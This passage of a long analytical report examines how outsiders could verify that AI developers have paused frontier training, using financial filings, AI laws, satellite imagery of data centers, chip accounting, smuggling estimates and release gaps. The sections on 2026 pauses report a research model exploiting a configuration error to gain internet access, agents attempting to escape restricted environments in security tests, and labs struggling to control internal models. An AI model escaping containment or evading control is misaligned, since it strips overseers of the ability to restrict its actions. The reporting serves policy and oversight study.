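| Quarterly and annual reports | Listed companies | 40–45 days after a quarter, 60–90 after a year | The same; executives who knowingly certify false reports risk up to 20 years in prison | Only if the company divides its compute costs |
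| Cloud backlog | Listed cloud providers, in those reports | The same | The same | No |
| Large customers | Listed chip suppliers, in those reports | The same | The same | No, and often without names |
| Data center debt | The borrower, sometimes only to its lenders | At the time of borrowing, then as agreed | Prosecution or lawsuits for fraud | No |

None of them can separate capabilities research from product work.

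### Listed companies, private companies and parts of larger groups

Private companies in the US generally don't have to publish their accounts. OpenAI was still private in late 2026, and Parekh wrote that it was expected to list the following year. Until then, outsiders have to piece its finances together from leaks and other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traces Anthropic through its backers' filings. Amazon's quarterly report listed $8.0 billion of notes it had bought from Anthropic, and a credit line that opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Investment funds revalue their stakes every quarter. An analyst can tell from such information that money and capacity are arriving, but not how the developer divides them between training and serving customers.

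Listing on a stock exchange makes a developer easier to observe, but the developer may later stop publishing the most useful figure, the split between research compute and customer compute. US rules do not require companies to publish it, and Anthropic could report less detail in future. Some Chinese developers have published similar prospectuses in Hong Kong.

A frontier effort inside a large group can be harder to observe than a private company, even though the group is publicly listed. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", together with other shared research and corporate costs. Google DeepMind's British company files its own accounts, up to nine months after the year ends, but its revenue comes from research for the rest of the group, and much of the compute it uses belongs to Google. Meta has reported results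 for only two businesses, its apps and its virtual-reality division, and most of its AI work falls under the apps. If either company halted a large training run and moved the chips to search or advertising, its published totals might not change.

SpaceX's AI earnings may be a poor guide to how much training xAI does. Parekh reports that the AI business drove SpaceX's first profit as a listed company, but some of that money is presumably rent from Anthropic. If xAI stopped training and rented the freed chips to a competitor, the AI business might look healthier than before.

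### What AI laws require developers to report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report directly on safety, which financial reports were not designed to cover.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model at release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or sooner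 if lives are in immediate danger.

The law therefore applies to unreleased models, which financial reports hardly cover. But the summaries of internal risk are confidential, and a developer doesn't have to disclose that it has started a training run or how much of its research its models carry out. California officials might learn that a developer is worried about an internal model, but a foreign government would see only the public framework.

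Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which also cover risks from internal use, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish yearly reports.

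The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. Since August 2025, a developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training compute reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that level in about three days. The developer must also keep technical documents that record, among other things, the compute and energy used in training, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public sees a summary of the training data and a list of the models the Commission considers to pose systemic risk.

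However, these duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, so it would probably never cover a model that a company built only for its own researchers. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their risk framework and a detailed report on each model by the time of release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

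| Law | Who receives the reports | What the public sees | Unreleased models and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Risk frameworks and reports on released models | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, kept confidential |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | New York's Department of Financial Services | Risk frameworks and the office's yearly reports | Frameworks must cover risks from internal use |
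| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries of training data and a list of the riskiest models | Notice may come before release, but purely internal models are probably exempt |

A developer that halted its large training runs would keep filing much of this paperwork because its existing models would still be in use. The EU would receive no new notices, but that could equally mean the developer was keeping its next model internal.

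SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban might not cover a false claim to have stopped training if the claim appeared only in a press release. If the developer had written the halt into its framework, lying about it would break the law. The developer could still amend the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

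SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, including for supplying misleading information. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

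## AI chips and data centers as physical evidence

A company's accounts show how much it spends on compute, and much of that spending is visible in its data centers. Data centers are also one of the few kinds of evidence that look similar for companies and governments, because a military computer gives off as much heat as a commercial one that uses the same amount of power. An outsider can estimate fairly well from pictures and documents how much computing a site can do.

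### Finding a data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures sites for its open database of AI data centers. The search usually starts with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and commercial databases. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a *New York Times* article. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

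From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together distinguish it: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators along its sides, and a substation that connects it to the grid. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is more likely to be a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The signs vary by country; in China, for example, substations are often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

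Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are enough to show land clearing and finished roofs. Counting cooling fans takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A small research group can therefore afford to watch a site it already knows about, but searching all of China would cost more than $140 million for a single pass, even at the lowest of those prices.

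Permits provide some details that the pictures don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. The generators can often power the whole site, but at the largest AI sites their capacity is increasingly well below the full load. The relevant permit may also be in another state. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI first powered its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

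Companies also volunteer information. Crusoe, which develops data centers, published the power capacity and chip count of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Elon Musk posts about xAI's sites on X.

Companies' statements about construction progress can be too optimistic. On April 21, 2025, the data center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a picture taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026. The same kind of picture would also expose a developer that kept building while pretending to have stopped.

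Of these sources, only satellite images are available without help from the developer or a local authority. Most of the documents exist because a private builder needs approval, customers or investors, so outsiders may have only satellite images of a military site.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI predicts the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships found in the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

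IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. The group assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

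One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives about 30 megawatts (MW) of cooling per tower, or 210.5 MW for all seven. A permit document lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

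The two figures for cooling capacity differ by less than 1%. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's computing equipment can draw between about 175 and 210 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. A cooling unit may remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The model is probably less accurate elsewhere, because they had tuned it on the same reference data. They expect 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

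Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The next step turns power into chips:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover everything else that draws power, such as memory, ordinary processors and networking. Together they multiply the chips' power draw by about 1.74 in a typical Nvidia system. An Nvidia B200 chip draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts, so 100 MW of IT power can run roughly 48,000 of them. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, giving a total of 120,000 H100-equivalents. The group compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a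 second. That is twice its speed in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed in the earlier examples.

Analysts seldom know which chips a building contains, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying shortly before it opened. A wrong guess about the chips can distort an estimate of computing capacity more than a miscount of the cooling fans. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They found 286 MW of IT power in four buildings, three of them running. Assuming that Huawei had filled the running buildings with its own Ascend chips, they estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

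Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents running on 824 MW. If Horinger's four buildings are similar in size, the campus has only about a third as much compute per megawatt as Abilene. If Huawei had filled part of the campus with smuggled Nvidia chips, the cooling towers could look the same, and the estimate of Horinger's compute would be far too low.

Independent sources help to catch such errors. For Abilene, the group has six estimates of total power, some from directly reported capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. A mistake about fan speed would not affect a chip count published by the builder, so agreement between the cooling and chip estimates is stronger evidence than a second picture of the same fans.

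### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute when it opened in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it has since grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% of global deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI also has to estimate the world total, using its figures on chip sales.

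The other half may be missing for reasons other than concealment, since the database mostly omits data centers that opened before 2024 and the researchers give priority to the largest sites. So 46% shouldn't be used as the detection probability, d, for a covert project. The value of d is probably close to 1 for a new gigawatt site in Texas, but it could be far below 46% for a modest site that a developer chose because it is obscure.

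Many sites of less than 100 MW may never appear in the news, though together they could hold a lot of compute. Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so the group's cooling model does not currently work for such buildings. The group expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

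Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not show who uses the site. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the parties often keep each tenant's share of a building secret. If one tenant stopped training and another took over its chips, the building would look the same from above.

The gap is widest in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of the group's data, shows three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes the small number to the limits of open sources. The database began with American sites, and local governments in the United States often put permits online. Permit publication varies much more elsewhere, and without permits analysts have little evidence of a site before construction starts.

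China also has fewer giant sites to find. Cottier and Bye searched its main computing hubs and found only two data centers likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. But Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and only about 11% of them were at Horinger by August. Most of the others must be at other sites, in storage or in transit.

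Official figures offer a rough check. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026) reports that computing capacity in Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops (3.63 × 10^20 operations a second) by August 2026. That equals about 180,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 370,000 if it refers to 16-bit. Either way, the region has much more compute than the Horinger campus, but a regional total doesn't show which buildings contain it or who uses them.

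### Halted building and halted training

In January 2025 Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of Fairwater, its Wisconsin data center. Satellite pictures show the halt clearly because the bare ground and unfinished buildings stay the same from one picture to the next. An observer checking a promise to stop construction would want this kind of evidence.

But Microsoft had made no such promise, and the pause did not require it to stop any training runs. The pause was also temporary. By November of that year, Epoch AI expected all of Fairwater to be running by September 2027. A rival government that took the idle site as evidence of restraint would have misread an ordinary schedule change.

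If Microsoft had instead kept building but stopped all its large training runs, the cranes would still be moving and the finished data centers would still have their roofs, generators and cooling units. The Federation of American Scientists finds that satellite imagery is generally better for tracking construction than for tracking activity at a finished site. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are there, but not what they are doing.

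An observer can sometimes tell whether a data center is running. At Horinger, one picture shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts" around them, a sign that they were turning when the satellite took the picture. Drones can record heat directly. So an outsider may notice if a developer switches off a whole data center.

If the developer moves the chips to serving customers, the vapor remains and the fans keep turning. A partial slowdown is also hard to interpret because, according to Epoch AI, data centers typically use only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, owing to idle time and maintenance. A developer can increase a site's compute without building anything by replacing old chips with more efficient ones that draw the same power, and the cooling equipment may stay the same.

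Physical limits are much easier to check when they apply to something outdoors. At its first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists uses the case to show how such images can be used to hold a company to its legal commitments. A cap on turbines, cooling units or new buildings could be checked the same way. Checking a cap on training would require evidence from an inspection inside the building.

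### Counting chips

Counting chips, as described earlier, is another way to look for a hidden project. This is feasible because only a few companies design the most advanced chips.

Analysts begin with production and sales. Suppliers often don't publish exact unit numbers, so analysts combine financial reports with estimates of prices and output for each type of chip. Using this method, they estimated by January 2026 that the world total was above 15 million H100-equivalents, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports. The total is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These chips added about 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

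Next, analysts assign the chips to owners, using company disclosures and known purchases, and compare the result with the data centers they have found. They allow for a delay, since a chip may take three or four months to get from the seller to a working server. *How to Catch a GPU* put the unaccounted remainder, the chips that analysts can't assign, at about a million.

The remainder is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so it is much less certain than either. An error of 1% in a world total of 15 million is 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what is running at Horinger. Chip accounting therefore can't show that a remainder of a few hundred thousand chips exists. A state with its own chip industry may also have chips that never appear in published sales.

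### Chips smuggled to China

Smugglers deliberately make the recorded owner of a chip differ from the real one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling estimate mentioned earlier is the most detailed public attempt to measure the smuggling that followed, and its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's AI compute.

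Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways, one of which tracks chips diverted from the legal supply chain. The researchers listed alleged diversions from indictments and press reports, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled them up to account for undetected cases. They assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. In choosing this rate, they drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The assumed rate is the largest source of uncertainty in this method.

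The other method uses the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added a share for buyers who import chips without a broker.

| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
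| From diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower because the group averages the results of the two models, but averaging helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and some of the same cases appear in both. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000, but started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose method the resale model also follows. The agreement between these estimates is therefore weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be.

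Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia located about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Nvidia's count does not show where they are now.

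*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) examines smaller transactions in more detail. Kondi, working for the Washington research group C4ADS, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers lacked the usual credentials. Kondi also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The study also examines Megaspeed, which has a complicated ownership structure and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

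Fifty-six chips fill seven ordinary servers, and at the price the universities paid, the 50 shipments would amount to about 440 chips. Kondi considers the findings almost certainly an undercount, but even a hundred times as many chips would be a small part of Epoch AI's median estimate. The records are useful mainly because they name the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry that satellite images of a campus would not show. If the state had classified a purchase, it would presumably not be in the records.

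### Why compute is a weak guide to capability

An observer who located every chip would still not know how good a model the owner could train on them, and outsiders have been getting this wrong. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. An earlier hint appears in Willison (2025), which quotes a writer whom Anthropic contacted after publication to explain that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

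A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can get the same model from fewer operations, with no visible change to its data centers. The later, reward-based phase of training can also add a lot of capability for little compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 did almost equally well at predicting text after pretraining, but on Anthropic's internal capability score, GPT-4o gets 127 and o1 gets 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the extra training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

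Laws that regulate models by the number of operations used in training are therefore likely to miss some capable ones. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

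The disclosure also makes small data centers more important. The 100 MW site described above, with 120,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. Horinger could do it in five weeks. Both are far smaller than Colossus 2, and Epoch AI worries that it may miss sites below about 100 MW.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, calls for publishing new training methods on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. In reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public data, roughly halved his own estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. But he pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers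 "most" models, so the largest ones may have used much more. He guessed that matching Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the better methods that appeared in 2026.

Chip counts remain useful for judging how much research a developer can do. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since testing new methods takes thousands of experiments. A developer with few chips might copy a frontier model from the previous year but struggle to discover new methods.

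A developer may also spread one training run over several sites. Each site works on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates over fiber-optic cable to produce a single model. Slow links can leave chips idle, but developers can reduce the loss by exchanging updates less often or compressing them. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry and cites Google's multi-campus clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio.

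A Chinese network linking computing centers in 40 cities opened in December 2025. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data center services and does not support the figure with a test on a frontier training run, so the claim is weak evidence that China could train a leading model over the network.

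Splitting a project across small sites does not necessarily make it harder to discover. If an observer had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of ten sites in a year, the probability of noticing at least one would be 65%. But a site found this way would look like an unremarkable data center of perhaps 10 MW, with nothing on the outside to connect it to the other nine.

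## Product releases, hiring and silence

Observers can learn little about a model from the chips and buildings that house it, but anyone with an account can test a released model. A release proves that the developer trained a model, though perhaps many months earlier. When releases slow or stop, observers have to judge whether the work has stopped too. This problem mostly concerns companies. If a military program has never released a model, the continued absence of releases is not evidence of whether it is still working on one.

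### What a quiet developer may be doing

A long gap between major models has at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happens inside | What might distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| A real stop | Large training runs end | Researchers leave for companies that still train; short-term compute contracts lapse |
| A failed run | The new model breaks in training or disappoints | Leaks about poor results; small updates to the old model |
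| A shortage of chips | Training competes with customers for capacity | Usage limits, closed sign-ups, higher prices |
| A safety hold | A finished model waits for tests or safeguards | An announcement; access for selected outsiders |
| A commercial choice | The old model still sells, or the new one costs too much to run | New features and lower prices for old models |
| Secret internal use | The model works for the developer's own researchers | Almost nothing until a big jump at the next release |

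Suppose an observer gives each of these six explanations a probability of 10% and leaves 40% for ordinary work that will soon produce a release. Suppose also that the chance of nine months without a major model is 90% under each of the six and 10% under ordinary work. After nine such months, the probability of ordinary work falls from 40% to 7%, but the probability of a real stop rises only from 10% to 16%, as does that of each of the other five explanations. In the odds formula, the silence multiplies the odds of a stop by about 1.7.

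Silence can be strong evidence that something has changed but weak evidence of a stop. An observer who forgot the other five explanations would become far too confident in a stop. If they started with a 20% chance of a stop and an 80% chance of ordinary work, the same silence would raise their confidence in a stop to 69%.

### Past gaps and their causes

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. By its own account, it spent the intervening months testing the model and making it safer. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older and weaker model, so anyone who judged OpenAI by its products that winter would have underestimated its best model by a generation. Microsoft had already built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine by February, but confirmed this only on the day of the release. Conversely, if OpenAI had halted all training in August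 2022, it could still have released its best model seven months later, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that it had broken a promise to stop training.

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The public first heard of the model less than two weeks before its announcement on April 7, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement where outsiders could read it. The model was unusually good at exploiting flaws in important software, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, which were to find and repair such flaws. These organizations could confirm that the model existed and what it could do, but not that safety was the only reason for the restriction, since a shortage of chips would also have been a reason to limit access.

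DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. It did not release its next major version, V4, until April 2026. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that failed attempts to train on Huawei's chips had delayed a successor to R1. If that report is right, both a failed run and a shortage of suitable chips contributed to the delay. DeepSeek probably had not stopped developing models, because it kept publishing papers and updating V3 throughout.

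Safe Superintelligence is the hardest of these companies to assess from outside. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion that September and a reported $2 billion the next April, without releasing a product. Because it had said from the start that it would release nothing earlier, its silence is equally likely whether the work is going well, going badly or not happening at all, so the multiplier is 1. In this respect the company resembles a state laboratory, although it is small and private and does no classified work.

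### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the July break-in at two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

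By September 11 OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company closed new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription to preserve capacity for existing subscribers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes both this and a staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause with rival developers. If OpenAI had cut back its training that week, an outsider could hardly have told whether the reason was caution or a shortage of chips.

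The second pause came after the weekend of September 19–20, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause became public within days, and Kahn (2026) reported it on September 26 in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that training resumed on October 1, which the company did not announce until October 23. The pause had lasted at most 12 days. A rival that stopped on September 26 and waited for news that OpenAI had resumed would have paused for more than twice as long.

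Outsiders can also easily misjudge what OpenAI had stopped. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that the company resumed reinforcement learning training (the reward-based phase after pretraining) and internal use of its most advanced models. Outsiders cannot see either activity, and OpenAI may never have paused pretraining.

Outsiders can check one part of the account. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, in the process. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's statement that it was testing its defenses, but the company could have found the flaw without halting training.

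Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability would help observers a great deal, because they could use a pause's published start, end and scope to work out beforehand what they should see. OpenAI shows no sign of wanting a lasting stop. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his colleagues call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

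### Anthropic's delay and its hold on releases

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions and values. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds his estimate that these companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

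Anthropic announced other measures with the delay. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

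| Measure | What an outsider can check | What rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | Very little; a much stronger model early in 2027 would raise doubts | That the run was due in November, and that no similar run is under way |
| Hold on general releases | Whether new frontier models go on sale | That the misuse filters are the reason |
| Transfer of staff | Public job profiles, and what the people themselves say | How much model-building they still do |
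| 14-day wait | Nothing | Everything that embedded evaluators do not confirm |

Satellite pictures or a leak from a data center could not establish the delay in the first row, because a delay is measured against the company's plan, and only Anthropic knew its plan. Even if the run had always been due in January, the chips would have done the same work in November and December.

Press coverage made the measures harder to tell apart. Nolan's headline describes a pause in the release of the next model, but the six-week delay is to its training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the delay does not affect the models already on sale, so customers would notice nothing until much later. A rival watching for new Claude models would be tracking the hold on releases, which does not limit how much Anthropic can train.

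Anthropic has reasons to tell the truth. It had been a listed company for 11 days when it made the announcement, and investors can sue over a materially false statement by its chief executive. Many of its employees would also know if the run had started. But its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so the announcement did not obviously hurt it with investors, and a rival should be cautious about reading it as proof that the company sacrificed something.

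Even if every word is true, the delay may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, used a model of AI progress to estimate its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research and development continue in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

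The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

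These medians come from wide distributions, and the group itself wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Its comparison is still a problem for anyone who hopes to observe restraint from outside, because the 14-day wait delays progress several times as much as the six-week postponement and leaves no trace an outsider could detect.

### How far internal models run ahead

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) reported that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their developers before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it planned to keep that model internal for months longer. Delaney and Acharya expected the gap between internal and released models to widen, because a company whose model speeds up research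 has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The account depends on employees whom outsiders cannot question, but it is consistent with Anthropic's hold on releases six days later. It also suggests that a developer may withhold a model from sale as too dangerous while still using it internally to write code.

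The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they saw performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other developers.

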